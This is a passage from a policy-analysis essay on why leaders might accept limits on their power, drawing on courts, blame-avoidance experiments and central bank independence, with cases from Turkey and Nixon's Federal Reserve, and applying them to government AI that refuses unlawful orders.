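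Ginsburg compared 18 post-communist countries, measuring dominance by the gap in seats between the two largest parties or blocs after the first election under the new constitution. Countries with wider gaps tended to have smaller courts, shorter terms for judges and less public access to the court. In Romania, where the gap was 59 percentage points, judges served six years and citizens could not bring cases. In Russia, where the gap was 6 points, judges served for life and those outside the government could bring cases.

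This supports the insurance theory, but the evidence is modest. Only the results for court size and for an index combining all three features were statistically significant, and a court with more judges isn't obviously more independent. The test counted lifetime appointments as 11 years, which Ginsburg calls somewhat arbitrary. Armenia gave its judges life terms despite a gap of 58 points.

Case histories add some support. In Israel, a secular elite of European origin dominated politics for decades. Its future grew less certain once power began to alternate between Likud and Labor in the late 1970s, and even less certain as religious parties gained support and immigrants arrived from the former Soviet Union. In 1992, secular politicians passed two Basic Laws that let the Supreme Court strike down legislation. In *Judicial Review in New Democracies* (2003), Ginsburg also found that judicial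 review served as insurance for prospective losers in Taiwan, Korea and Mongolia.

Judicial review is harder to explain in autocracies. Nearly three-quarters of constitutions now provide for it, including those of many non-democracies, according to Ginsburg and Versteeg in *Models of Constitutional Review*. Ginsburg had written in 2002 that autocrats have no need for it. Some autocracies' courts may be for show, and others may help the ruler to control officials, so a constitution that provides for judicial review is weak evidence that its drafters feared losing an election.

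Maria Popova makes the most damaging objection in *Judges and Politicians*, a chapter on the origins of judicial independence. She argues that in new democracies, leaders who expect to lose put more pressure on the courts, because obedient courts can help them avoid defeat. A judge can strike a rival from the ballot or jail the businessman who funds the rival's campaign. One such ruling may destroy a party that is little more than its leader's campaign organization, while an established party with thousands of donors and local branches would survive it.

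These leaders also have less reason to invest in the future, since each election may be the last. They can pressure judges through old informal channels, and the press may be too weak to expose them. If they fear prosecution after leaving office, they can collect compromising material on their opponents instead of making the courts independent. Popova accepts that insurance may work in established democracies, where politicians expect to compete for decades.

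Governments in Georgia, Ukraine and Kyrgyzstan faced this choice between 2003 and 2005, when disputed elections led to mass protests. They put considerable pressure on their supreme courts instead of freeing them in preparation for defeat, but the courts sided with the opposition anyway. By contrast, Vladimir Putin's government was secure enough after the 2003 elections that it did not need to fight over party registration in court. It changed the registration law, which effectively eliminated two democratic parties before the 2007 elections.

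In the worked model, these weak governments are incumbents whose tool can already decide the election. Their odds of winning without it may be even or worse, but whether they accept checks depends on their odds with it. Government AI could put leaders in established democracies in the same position if it gave them a way to stay in office that they now lack. Close elections would then make unchecked AI more tempting.

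Judges can also rule independently without any leader having chosen to let them. The political scientist Gretchen Helmke found that Argentina's Supreme Court justices turned against governments on their way out, to protect themselves from the next one. Popova calls these justices "rats abandoning a sinking ship". Where studies find bolder courts when elections are close, the cause may therefore be judges' fear of the next government as well as politicians' desire for insurance. Personally loyal AI would have no career to save and no reason to desert a failing leader, so a country that adopted it would also lose the protection that such desertions provide.

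Popova also warns that weak leaders may pass reforms to look committed to the rule of law while still pressuring judges in private. Checks on AI would encourage the same pretense if leaders could secretly remove them.

### Subordinates

Leaders have a more familiar reason to want limits on their subordinates, who know more about their own work than their superiors do and can use that advantage for their own ends. The economist William Niskanen argued in 1971 that agencies extract much larger budgets than legislators would like. Later scholars, whose work de Figueiredo reviews, replied that politicians control agencies by choosing their staff, powers and procedures in advance. Politicians do not have to watch an agency constantly if something will alert them when it misbehaves.

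AI that refuses and reports unlawful orders would serve this purpose well. An intelligence chief could not use it to spy on cabinet ministers, and a general could not use it to plan a coup. Such a system might appeal to a leader with no interest in self-restraint, or to an autocrat, who has more to fear from generals than from voters.

Leaders who fear only their subordinates will want checks that apply to everyone but themselves. In 1962 President John F. Kennedy ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, which made it harder for a commander or an ally to use a weapon without permission but did not restrain the president. Similarly, a leader who fears only subordinates will want AI that holds them to the law but exempts the leader, which amounts to personally loyal AI.

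An aide who steals the president's credentials, or a general who takes the president prisoner, could also use the exemption. Suppose it is worth 10 to the president, who would suffer a loss of 200 if someone else captured it. Once the chance of capture exceeds 5 percent, even a selfish president should give up the exemption and choose AI that refuses unlawful orders from anyone. Good security weakens this motive, because a president who is confident that nobody else can use the exemption has no selfish reason to give it up.

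### Rivals and one's own party

Labour won a landslide on May 1, 1997, after 18 years in opposition. Five days later Gordon Brown, the new chancellor of the exchequer, gave up control of British interest rates by announcing that the Bank of England would set them. His decision is hard to explain as a way to constrain a likely successor or disloyal officials. If governments limit their powers as insurance against losing office, a party this secure should have kept control of rates.

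*Gordon Unbound* (2013), by Sebastián Dellepiane-Avellaneda, explains Gordon Brown's decision to let the Bank of England set interest rates as "heresthetic", the political scientist William Riker's word for winning by changing the terms of a contest instead of persuading anyone. Labour governments had devalued the pound in 1967 and borrowed from the International Monetary Fund in 1976, and the Conservatives had long presented the party as unfit to run the economy. Once the Bank set rates, the Conservatives could no longer warn that a Labour chancellor would cut them to please voters. Labour politicians and union leaders who wanted lower rates had to argue with the Bank instead of with Brown.

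Brown also kept much of his power. He still chose the inflation target, and he could tax and spend more freely once investors had stopped worrying about interest rates. Reassuring investors was a means of disarming the Conservatives, so the two motives are hard to separate. The decision therefore also fits the models of credible commitment, and one case cannot show which motive mattered more.

The Conservatives opposed the reform at first but accepted it in 2000. A later majority in Parliament could have repealed the law, so it survived more because the opposition changed its mind than because of any legal obstacle.

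A popular leader might choose AI that answers to institutions for similar reasons. If opponents were campaigning on the fear that the government would use AI to spy on them, credible checks would take that issue away. The checks would also give the leader an excuse to refuse party colleagues who wanted the tax office's AI to investigate their enemies. But the leader would have good reason to limit only the uses that voters already feared, as Brown gave up control of interest rates but kept control of the budget.

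## Experiments and studies on delegating decisions to avoid blame

After the Bank of England took over setting interest rates, British homeowners facing higher mortgage payments could blame the Bank instead of Gordon Brown. Leaders may give up a decision for this reason alone, if the blame would hurt them more than keeping the power would help. Machiavelli advised princes to leave unpopular measures to others and hand out favors themselves.

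*The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (Weaver, 1986) argues that voters are more sensitive to losses than to gains, so politicians care more about escaping blame than about winning credit. They will even give up a power that offers good chances to claim credit. Christopher Hood's *The Blame Game* (2011) describes how officeholders avoid blame by managing the news, moving responsibility to other bodies, or adopting fixed rules that leave nobody with a choice to defend. AI that refuses certain orders could serve both as a body that takes on responsibility and as a fixed rule.

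A leader can often escape blame without accepting any real limit. In 1940 the political scientist Pendleton Herring compared the president to a supreme commander who gives each general an objective and disgraces those who fail. Morris Fiorina argued in 1982 that legislators who give an agency a broad mandate avoid, or at least disguise, their responsibility for what it does. In an earlier book, Fiorina pointed out that members of Congress also earn gratitude by helping constituents who have trouble with an agency. Such members want an agency that will take the blame but still respond to their requests.

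### Which decisions politicians give away

Alesina and Tabellini (2005), in *Why Do Politicians Delegate?*, model politicians who want to win elections and officials who want to look competent. In the simplest version, voters don't mind risk and compare the incumbent's results with what an average replacement would deliver. Incumbents then have an even chance of re-election whether or not they delegate. They therefore keep the tasks that benefit them more than they burden them, and delegate the rest.

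Politicians also prefer to hand over risky policies, so that officials can take the blame if something goes wrong. Monetary policy is one example, and central banks often serve as scapegoats. Politicians keep control of trade policy, which attracts campaign contributions, and of decisions that divide money among groups, which help them build winning coalitions.

Politicians' choices about what to delegate may not serve the public. In Alesina and Tabellini's *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (2007), voters who did not know which group they would belong to would generally prefer an unelected official to divide money among the groups, provided they could instruct the official to be fair. Elected politicians would still keep that task for themselves.

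By this reasoning, a leader might gladly let an independent AI system decide which prisoners to parole, because one bad release can ruin a career, but would be reluctant to let it control contracts, grants or tax audits, which leaders can use to reward friends and hurt enemies. Those are the areas where the public most needs a system that refuses improper orders.

The 2005 model also assumes that politicians can take back a delegated task after the next election, so they never bind themselves for long. In the model, they delegate because it suits them at the time.

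### Who gets punished

In *Shifting the Blame* (2012), Bartling and Fischbacher tested whether people who delegate an unfair choice escape punishment for it. They put students in Zurich into groups of four. One student, the dictator, could either give everyone 5 points or give 9 each to themselves and a second student and 1 each to the other two. The dictator could also pass the decision to the second student, who then had to make it. Afterward, one of the other two could spend a point to take up to 7 points from the rest of the group. Each point was worth three Swiss francs.

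Dictators who made the unfair choice themselves lost 4.27 points on average. If they delegated and the second student chose unfairly, the dictators lost only 1.31 points and the second student lost 3.96. When nobody could punish them, 17 percent of dictators delegated, compared with 56 percent when the receivers could. Delegating was the most profitable option, with an expected payoff of 5.93 points, against 4.80 for the fair choice and 4.73 for the unfair one. When other students played ten rounds, they delegated more often in the later rounds, and the receivers still mainly punished whoever had made the choice.

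The second student was a poor check on the dictator because both gained equally from an unfair split, yet most of the blame still shifted away from the dictator. In an experiment by Lucas Coffman that Bartling and Fischbacher describe, people punished a dictator less for taking $10 from a go-between, who then had nothing to share with the recipient, than for keeping the money directly. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) cites other work in which blame shifted to delegates who were effectively powerless. A leader who wants only to avoid blame may not need a delegate with any independence.

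Delegating to a die protected dictators less than delegating to a person. In another version of the Zurich game, dictators could delegate only to a die, which had a 40 percent chance of landing on the unfair split. When it did, dictators who had delegated lost 2.98 points, compared with 4.64 for those who chose the unfair split themselves.

Bartling and Fischbacher explain this by measuring how much each person's action raised the chance of an unfair result. In the main game, that chance was about 39 percent before anyone had acted, based on how the students behaved. It rose to 40 percent when the dictator delegated and to 100 percent when the second student chose the unfair split, so nearly all the responsibility fell on the second student. A die cannot be responsible for anything, so when the dictator delegates to one, only the dictator is responsible. How well an AI system shields a leader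 from blame may therefore depend on whether people think of it as a person making a choice or as a die.

### Passing the decision to a machine

Experiments with machines have given conflicting results. Feier and colleagues had 149 people at a German university solve logic puzzles, then choose whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine someone else's pay. That person could reward or punish them for the choice. After a bad result, those who had relied on a machine received 12.96 units on average and those who had used their own answers received 8.53, a difference of about 44 euro cents. Those who had delegated to another person received only about one unit more than those who had used their own answers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment concerned honest mistakes, and its comparison between machine and human delegates is weaker than it looks, because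 the researchers tested each kind of delegate against people's own work and did not test the two against each other.

In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) let decision-makers either keep 100 points or keep 60 and give 40 to a charity. Some first read advice from a person or an AI model, GPT-4. Then 633 Americans could spend up to 20 of their own points to punish the decision-makers. On average, they spent 5.41 points punishing a selfish decision-maker who had received no advice, 4.35 if a human had recommended the selfish choice, and 4.33 if the AI had. They held decision-makers more responsible for following the AI than for following a human, but did not punish them more.

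Two surveys disagree on whether using AI reduces the blame that government receives. Tao, Wan and Wen (2025), in *The effects of artificial intelligence and victims' deservingness information*, found that 1,098 Chinese citizens blamed the authorities less for errors that AI had made or helped to make. Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*, found that 2,483 people in the Netherlands held public bodies equally responsible whether an algorithm or staff had discriminated. The surveys covered different countries and different kinds of failure, so it is hard to tell which difference explains the disagreement.

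The Dutch respondents did assign less responsibility when an outside developer had built the algorithm. This could encourage governments to avoid blame by buying algorithms from companies that have no power to restrain them. For example, the US military's AI suppliers must not be able to block its systems, but the military could still blame them.

People may also blame the human more when the partner is a machine. In four studies by Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, about 1,800 participants read about a bank loan team that had, for example, discriminated against applicants. Participants gave the human 7 to 14 points more responsibility on a 100-point scale when the teammate was an AI than when it was another person, seemingly because they thought the AI had less freedom to act otherwise. Similarly, *Do people expect different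 behavior from large language models* (2026) reports that people thought an unfair split of money even less appropriate when a machine made it on someone's behalf.

All these experiments concern harm that a machine caused or encouraged. A leader whose AI answers to institutions would more often want cover for something the AI had refused to do. The closest evidence on refusals comes from Leib and colleagues, whose evaluators spent 6.12 points punishing selfish people who had ignored advice to be generous, compared with 5.41 for selfish people who had received no advice. A recorded objection from an AI system might likewise increase the blame a president faces for going ahead. But selfish advice reduced the punishment, so a president who cares only about avoiding blame would rather have a system that approves everything, and a personally loyal AI that certified every order as lawful might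 serve that purpose.

### Closing military bases

Many members of the US Congress agreed in the 1980s that the country had too many military bases, but each fought to keep the ones at home. A 1977 law gave them many ways to delay a closure, and the Pentagon closed no major base for the next decade. In 1988 Congress let a commission draw up a list of bases to close. Under the procedure Congress adopted in 1990, the Pentagon proposed closures and an independent commission revised the proposals. The president could send the list back once for changes, but had to accept or reject it as a whole. If the president accepted it, the closures went ahead unless Congress passed a resolution against the entire list within 45 days.

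Congress never rejected a list from the base-closure commission. A member whose district lost a base could denounce the commission and vote against the list, knowing that colleagues whose bases were safe would let it through. The four rounds between 1988 and 1995 closed 97 major bases, and a fifth in 2005 closed more than 20 others.

The commission could change the Pentagon's list of proposed closures. In 2005, for example, it removed the submarine base at New London, Connecticut, and the Portsmouth Naval Shipyard in Maine. Members of Congress wanted someone else to choose the bases because they feared blame. But they had long suspected that administrations used closures to punish opponents, so they insisted on an independent commission that would not simply repeat the president's choices.

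That distrust returned in 1995, when the commission voted to close two large Air Force bases in California and Texas, states with many votes in the coming presidential election. Bill Clinton accepted the list but backed a plan to keep many of the jobs there by bringing in private contractors. Republicans accused him of playing politics with the process, and Congress did not authorize another round for six years. It was free to refuse because its earlier authorization had expired. Congress had bound itself for only a few lists at a time, and only when most members wanted the result.

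### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, automated the recovery of supposed welfare overpayments. It took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. A student who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second appeared to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those when they had correctly claimed benefits. The government then demanded money back unless the student could prove the figure wrong. The government unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people.

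The calculation was far simpler than modern AI, but *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites the scheme as a documented case of automated decisions causing widespread harm without adequate legal control. The royal commission that investigated the scheme did not accept automation as an excuse. Its July 2023 report criticized several former ministers and found that Scott Morrison, social services minister when the scheme began, had allowed the cabinet to be misled about it. Morrison rejected the findings.

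By then he had already been prime minister, taking office in 2018 and winning an election in May 2019 while the scheme was still running. The Dutch government had a similar experience. *How Algorithmic Systems Automate Inequality* (O'Sullivan, 2026) says the government presented its automated system for detecting childcare benefit fraud as a way to replace officials' discretion with objective risk scores. The authorities wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, and the cabinet resigned in January 2021. Two months later Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party won the most seats, and he stayed in office.

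Automation gave ministers little protection once investigators could trace who had approved it, but tracing this took years. A leader who looks only as far as the next election might consider that delay enough protection. Shifting blame can also hurt leaders politically. In *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here?*, Miller and Reeves found that executives do better after a crisis if they accept responsibility than if they try to deflect it, because accepting it makes citizens think more highly of their leadership.

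### "The system will not allow it"

Governments wanted to close bases and recover debts, but a leader may also want help in *not* doing something. Suppose a major donor asks a president to have the tax office audit a competitor. Granting the request would do the president 15 units of expected political harm through scandal, and refusing it would do 10 through lost support. A president who is free to choose will refuse and suffer the 10 units of harm. If the donor believes the president has no way to order the audit, refusing does the president no harm.

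The limit would also block improper orders that the president would like to give, such as an audit of an enemy. If each of those orders is worth 20 to the president, the limit benefits only a president who receives more than two unwelcome requests from friends for every such order.

American presidents already have a version of this excuse. A 1998 law makes it a crime for the president, the vice president or their staffs to ask the Internal Revenue Service to audit a particular taxpayer. Tax officials who receive such a request must report it to an inspector general. If a tax office had few human officials left, AI that refused and reported such requests would extend the same rule to it.

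Voters rarely know whether a president could have changed a system's settings, so a check that merely looks independent may satisfy them. A donor with friends in the White House is harder to fool. If told that the system will not allow an audit, the donor will ask the president to change the system. The excuse works on such donors only if the president really can't change the system, or at least not quickly and quietly. A leader who wants protection from allies, and not only from voters, therefore has a reason to choose a real check.

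A president could still try to keep a secret override, use it for a few close friends, and tell everyone else that the system forbids it. This would work until a donor who had been refused learned that the president had made an exception for another. As with the captains in Myerson's model, much depends on whether the leader's supporters talk to each other.

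## Cross-country statistics on independent central banks

A government that makes its central bank independent gives up control of interest rates, even in the months before an election, when low rates would help it most. Garriga (2025), in *Revisiting Central Bank Independence in the World*, counted 345 legal reforms between 1970 and 2023 that increased a central bank's independence and 74 that reduced it.

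Central bank independence is the best-measured case of leaders giving up a power. Almost every country has a central bank, researchers can read and score the law that governs it, and the reform has one main aim, low inflation, which statisticians already measure. Acemoglu, Querubín and colleagues (2008) chose to study central banks for this last reason in *When Does Policy Reform Work?*. Judicial reform and financial liberalization have broader aims, so it is harder to tell whether they have worked.

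### Scoring the law

Most studies use an index from Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992), in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*. It scores 16 features of a central bank's law from 0 to 1 and combines them with these weights:

| Part of the law | Weight | Example of a provision with the top score |
|---|---|---|
| The governor | 0.20 | A term of more than eight years |
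| Making policy | 0.15 | The bank alone formulates monetary policy |
| Objectives | 0.15 | Stable prices come first, and the bank has the final word in a conflict |
| Lending to the government | 0.50 | The bank may make no direct advances |

One of the four items on the governor concerns dismissal. A law scores 0 if the executive can dismiss the governor unconditionally and 0.83 if it allows dismissal only for reasons unrelated to policy. The second law provides *removal protection*, a rule that lets a leader dismiss an official only for stated causes, such as misconduct. The item makes up a quarter of the governor's 0.20 weight, so adding removal protection raises a country's total by only about 0.04. A law with no provision for dismissal scores the full 1, although it may protect a governor less than an explicit rule would.

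For the 1980s, West Germany scored 0.69, the United States 0.48, the United Kingdom 0.27 and Poland 0.10. These scores describe laws, and practice can differ greatly. Argentina scored 0.40 and gave its central bank governors a four-year term, but by tradition they offered to resign whenever the government or the finance minister changed, and they lasted about a year on average. Japan scored only 0.18, but its inflation was 3 percent because the finance ministry itself strongly opposed inflation.

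Garriga applied the same criteria to 192 countries. *Trends in central bank independence* (Romelli, 2025) covers 155 countries but goes back to 1923. Its index also scores a bank's control of its own finances and what it must disclose. Romelli counts 370 reforms and finds that the trend toward independence has not stopped. Garriga also finds an upward trend, but with many reversals. Of 174 reforms since 2000, 42 reduced independence overall. Legal protection for governors has not grown on average since then, and it has shrunk in Latin America and the Caribbean.

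### Which governments adopt independence

Central bank independence did not spread steadily between 1950 and 1989, as it should have if it were simply good for every country. In a sample of 72 countries, 13 made their central banks more independent and 12 made them less so, according to Bernhard, Broz and Clark (2002), in *The Political Economy of Monetary Institutions*. Many more countries adopted independence in the 1990s, some of them under outside pressure. The Maastricht Treaty made independence a condition of joining Europe's monetary union, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) pressed Zimbabwe to change its law in 1995. These governments accepted a limit in return for something they wanted, as the rulers in the formal models do, but the other party to the bargain was foreign.

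Several scholars have applied the insurance theory to central banks. Delia Boylan studied outgoing autocrats who made the central bank independent to restrict the democrats who would replace them. But when William Bernhard tested the idea across countries, he found that governments whose likely successors had different priorities were no more likely to have independent central banks. The evidence for the theory is stronger for constitutional courts, perhaps because courts, unlike central banks, can protect a defeated party from prosecution.

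Other explanations have done little better. Bernhard found no link between central bank independence and left-wing or right-wing parties in the 1970s and 1980s, and parties of both kinds carried out reforms after that. Left-wing parties might want an independent bank to prove that they can be trusted with the economy, as Gordon Brown did, and right-wing parties might want one because their voters dislike inflation. The most promising result comes from Bernhard and David Leblang, who found that cabinets in 16 parliamentary democracies, especially coalitions, could last longer if they had an independent central bank or a fixed exchange rate. Parties that disagreed about interest rates no longer had to settle the matter among themselves.

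Bernhard and Leblang also argue that where defeat would be very damaging, or where a small loss of votes would mean losing many seats, leaders keep every tool that might win votes. Popova makes a similar argument about courts.

### Something has to be visible

A government can also restrain itself by pegging its currency to another at a fixed rate. Broz (2002), in *Political System Transparency and Monetary Commitment Regimes*, argues that a peg suits closed political systems because anyone can check it. If the government creates too much money, the central bank uses up its foreign reserves defending the peg, which then collapses in public. Richard Cooper found that a devaluation roughly doubled the chance that a government would fall.

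Breaches of a central bank's independence are much harder to see. A president can telephone the governor and hint at a change in the law. If inflation then rises, the government can blame an unexpected shock, and few people could prove otherwise. In a democracy, though, bondholders and pensioners lose money from inflation, opposition politicians gain from exposing the president, and reporters are free to publish the story. Broz concludes that an open political system and an easily observed device can each make up for the lack of the other.

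Broz tested this first on more than 100 countries between 1973 and 1995. After adjusting for wealth, size, trade and other factors, the most autocratic countries had a 58 percent chance of pegging their currencies, compared with 44 percent for the most democratic. The test did not examine who chose an independent central bank. Bernhard and colleagues sorted countries by whether their central banks were more or less independent than usual and their exchange rates more or less fixed. All four combinations were about equally common, so the two devices are not neat alternatives. Autocrats may also peg because a collapse of the peg would harm them less than it would harm democratic leaders. Broz doubts this because the soldiers and wealthy families who support an autocrat tend to want a strong currency, but did not test it.

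A second test compared 69 countries from 1973 to 1989. Legal independence was associated with lower inflation only in the most democratic countries, which scored above about 8 on a scale from −10 to 10. Among countries with weak civil liberties, those with more legal independence had higher inflation, though these estimates were very uncertain. Broz suggests that the least trusted governments may try hardest to advertise their central bank's independence. Exchange-rate pegs were associated with lower inflation regardless of the political system.

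Transparency in the enforcing institution may also help. *Transparency, democratic accountability, and the economic consequences of monetary institutions* finds that the cost of bringing down inflation in the 1990s was lower where central banks were more transparent, while formal oversight by parliament had no clear effect.

By Broz's reasoning, a rule that military AI must refuse unlawful orders might be believable in a democracy even if few people could inspect the software, as long as engineers could safely talk to reporters and legislators. An autocrat who made the same promise would need a device that people could check without help from a free press, as they can check an exchange rate, and probably nothing about a military planning system is that easy to read.

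### Does independence lower inflation?

In an early study, published in 1993, Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers found that industrial countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation, with no apparent loss of employment. Cukierman and colleagues found a similar pattern for inflation in 21 industrial countries between 1950 and 1989. They estimated that inflation was three to four percentage points lower under a law like West Germany's than under one like Belgium's, which scored 0.17 on their zero-to-one index of legal independence.

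In 51 developing countries, the study found no link between a central bank's legal independence and inflation. The best predictor of inflation was how often the bank's governor changed. If a country that replaced its governor every five years had 10 percent inflation, the study's estimate implies about 21 percent for a similar country that replaced its governor every two years. The influence seems to run both ways, because high inflation in one decade also predicted faster turnover in the next.

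Even in the industrial countries, the limits on lending to the government accounted for the result, and the rules on the governor, policymaking and objectives added nothing significant. A ban on a particular act may restrain a government better than a general promise to leave an official alone, perhaps because a breach is easier to recognize. If that is true of AI as well, a precise list of orders that a system must refuse would restrain a leader better than an impressive title for the person who supervises it.

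The economist Adam Posen objected in 1995 that laws making central banks independent may not be what keeps inflation low. In Bernhard and colleagues' summary of his argument, a central bank fights inflation firmly only when groups that dislike inflation, such as the financial industry, are strong enough to defend the bank. Suppose every country with a strong financial lobby has 3 percent inflation and an independent central bank, and every other country has 8 percent inflation and a dependent one. Inflation would be five points lower in the countries with independent banks, but a country without the lobby would gain nothing by copying their laws. Broz's results held up when adjusted for the size of the financial sector, but size is a crude measure of political strength.

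Cristina Bodea and Raymond Hicks argued in 2015, as Broz had, that independence works best in democracies. Acemoglu and colleagues studied inflation after reforms and reached a different conclusion. They expected little change where rulers already faced strong constraints, because inflation there was usually low, as in Britain in the 1990s. They expected the same where rulers faced hardly any constraints, because those rulers could ignore the law. Zimbabwe's 1995 reform, for example, did not prevent the high inflation that followed under Robert Mugabe. The researchers therefore expected reform to help most in countries between these extremes, and they found that inflation did fall there.

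The evidence for the weakly constrained countries is less solid than the Zimbabwean example suggests. Acemoglu and colleagues could rule out that reform had the same effect in strongly constrained countries as in the middle group, but they generally could not rule this out for weakly constrained ones. Their results are also hard to reconcile with Broz's, which show a benefit only in the most democratic countries. This may be partly because Broz compared average inflation across countries before 1990, while many of the reforms that Acemoglu and colleagues studied came later, when the strongest democracies had less inflation to reduce.

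### Ways around the law

A leader who gives up one tool may use another more heavily. Acemoglu and colleagues call this the *seesaw effect*, and found some evidence that government spending rose after reform in the same middle group of countries where inflation fell. In Colombia in the 1970s, President Misael Pastrana broadened his support by having the central bank give easy credit to favored firms and industries. Ernesto Samper needed support even more in the mid-1990s, after it was revealed that he had received money from the Cali drug cartel. By then the bank was independent, so he relied more on pay raises for public employees and on military spending. Similarly, a president who could not use the tax office's AI against opponents might turn to an agency that the limit did not cover.

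Leaders can also keep the law on central bank independence and appoint a friendly governor. *(In)dependent Central Banks* (Ioannidou, Lambert and colleagues, 2025) examined 317 appointments in 57 countries between 1985 and 2020, using biographies, press reports and a survey of 262 economists. The laws became much stronger over this period, but the governors did not become more independent. Where central banks were free to set monetary policy, reforms meant to shield governors from politics were associated with *more* political appointments. This association was weaker in countries under outside scrutiny because they were trying to join the European Union or had an IMF program.

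Countries whose central bank governors were one standard deviation more independent (a typical gap between governors) had inflation 0.46 percentage points lower and a 4.1-point lower chance of a sovereign debt crisis. Ioannidou and colleagues acknowledge that governments already in trouble may be more inclined to appoint allies, so they also looked at investors' reactions. In the 11 days around an announcement, the same difference in independence raised the return on government bonds by 0.12 percent. The effect is small, but other causes are less likely to explain a change over such a short period.

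The equivalent for AI would be a statute that requires systems to refuse unlawful orders, while a loyalist decides which orders the systems treat as unlawful. The statute could remain in force for years without restraining the president.

### What the correlations leave open

Countries do not adopt central bank independence laws at random. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* lists the objection that a desire for stability may produce independent banks, rather than the reverse. Countries also tend to adopt several reforms together. Argentina, for example, tied its peso to the dollar shortly before it made its central bank independent, and inflation was already falling by then. Acemoglu and colleagues warn that their own results are correlations and do not establish that independence caused the decline in inflation.

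Another difficulty is that earlier datasets, Garriga found, tended to leave out authoritarian countries and those with less independent central banks. In the fuller data, which cover 186 countries from 1971 to 2022, independence is still associated with lower inflation. But the association with unemployment is clear in the full sample and disappears in two of the three smaller ones. Older findings about autocracies therefore deserve particular caution. An index also can't show why a leader signed a law. A president who wanted to resist temptation and one who only wanted an IMF loan would get the same score.

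Findings about interest rates may not carry over to the use of force. Investors stand to lose money when a leader attacks the central bank, and they can sell the country's bonds within minutes. People threatened by an unlawful military order may not learn of it in time, and may have no comparable way to punish the leader. Success is also harder to measure. Inflation figures are published every month, but an AI system that has never refused an order might be deterring unlawful orders very well or might be broken.

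Like a central bank, an AI system could carry out its own decisions. Because a central bank sets rates itself, a president who wants lower rates has to persuade the governor, replace the governor or change the law. A court that forbids a military operation has to rely on soldiers to obey it, but an AI system that planned the operation or flew the aircraft could itself refuse.

The damage is much harder to reverse when a restraint on military force fails than when central bank independence does. Voters can still remove a government that bullies its central bank into cutting rates, but not one that uses the army to cancel the next election. A device that restrained leaders most of the time might therefore be good enough for monetary policy but far too unreliable for soldiers or armed drones.

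## Case histories of leaders who weakened central bank independence

In 2001, after a financial crisis, Turkey passed a law that gave its central bank the power to set interest rates and made stable prices the bank's main objective. Both provisions were still in force in October 2022, when inflation reached about 86 percent. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan had taken control of interest rates without repealing either one, mainly by changing who ran the bank.

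### Turkey

Erdoğan believes that high interest rates cause inflation, while most economists believe they reduce it. Before the election of June 2018, he told foreign investors he intended to take a larger role in monetary policy. In July, as Turkey changed from a parliamentary to a presidential system, he issued decrees that let him appoint the governor and deputy governors himself and ended the governor's guaranteed five-year term.

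Turkey's central bank resisted Erdoğan at first. The lira plunged in August 2018, and in September the governor, Murat Çetinkaya, raised the main interest rate to 24 percent, hours after Erdoğan had called for lower rates. Erdoğan dismissed him in July 2019 and said publicly that Çetinkaya had failed to cut rates when told to. His successor, Murat Uysal, cut the rate to 8.25 percent within a year.

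When the lira weakened again in 2020, Erdoğan dismissed Uysal too and appointed Naci Ağbal, a former finance minister, who raised the rate to 19 percent. Erdoğan dismissed Ağbal in March 2021, two days after the last increase, and the lira fell by as much as 15 percent when markets reopened. The next governor, Şahap Kavcıoğlu, had criticized high rates in a newspaper column. He waited six months and then cut the rate four months in a row. During those months, Erdoğan dismissed three members of the bank's rate-setting committee. The lira lost more than 40 percent of its value against the dollar in 2021.

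| Date | Event | Main interest rate | Annual inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | Last full month under Çetinkaya | 24% | 16% |
| October 2020 | Last full month under Uysal | 10.25% | 12% |
| March 2021 | Dismissal of Ağbal | 19% | 16% |
| October 2022 | Inflation peaks | 10.5% | 86% |
| May 2023 | Erdoğan wins re-election | 8.5% | 40% |
| May 2024 | Inflation peaks again | 50% | 75% |
| December 2025 | Rates are coming down | 38% | 31% |

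Energy prices and the pandemic's aftermath raised inflation in most countries in 2022, but in the euro area it peaked at less than 11 percent. The Turkish government also hid part of the cost of low rates. From December 2021 it promised to compensate savers with special lira accounts if the currency fell by more than the interest they earned. This slowed the switch from lira to dollars but left the public to cover savers' losses. The central bank reported a loss of about 818 billion lira for 2023, largely because of these accounts.

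Erdoğan reversed course after winning another term in May 2023. He appointed Mehmet Şimşek, whom investors trusted, as finance minister and named a new central bank governor. By March 2024 the bank had raised its rate from 8.5 to 50 percent. Businesses and households had to pay far more to borrow. Inflation rose again before it fell, and at the end of 2025 it was still about twice as high as when Erdoğan dismissed Çetinkaya. The bank did not regain its independence, since it could raise rates because Erdoğan had decided to let it.

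### Nixon and Burns

Richard Nixon pressured the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, without dismissing anyone. He believed a weak economy and tight money had cost him the 1960 election, and he did not want to lose the same way in 1972. In 1970 he made his friend and adviser Arthur Burns chair of the Fed. At the swearing-in, Nixon joked that he respected Burns's independence but hoped Burns would independently conclude that Nixon's views were right.

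The pressure on Burns was heaviest in late 1971. He wrote in his diary, which the public could not read until 2008, that Nixon had sent a stern letter urging him to expand the money supply and predicting disaster if he didn't. In February 1972, in a conversation he was secretly taping, Nixon told an adviser that "war is going to be declared" if Burns did not give in.

In *Political Pressure on the Fed*, Drechsel (2026) used the episode to estimate how such pressure affects prices. Drechsel counted more than 800 meetings, calls and other contacts with Fed officials in presidents' daily schedules from 1933 to 2016, including 160 under Nixon and only 6 under Bill Clinton. A president may also call the Fed for advice in a recession, so the count alone does not measure pressure. Drechsel therefore used a statistical model to identify times when contacts rose, interest rates fell and prices rose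 by more than earlier economic conditions would predict. Drechsel also assumed that political pressure was the main reason contacts jumped in late 1971, when Nixon and Burns were in contact 17 times in each of two successive quarters.

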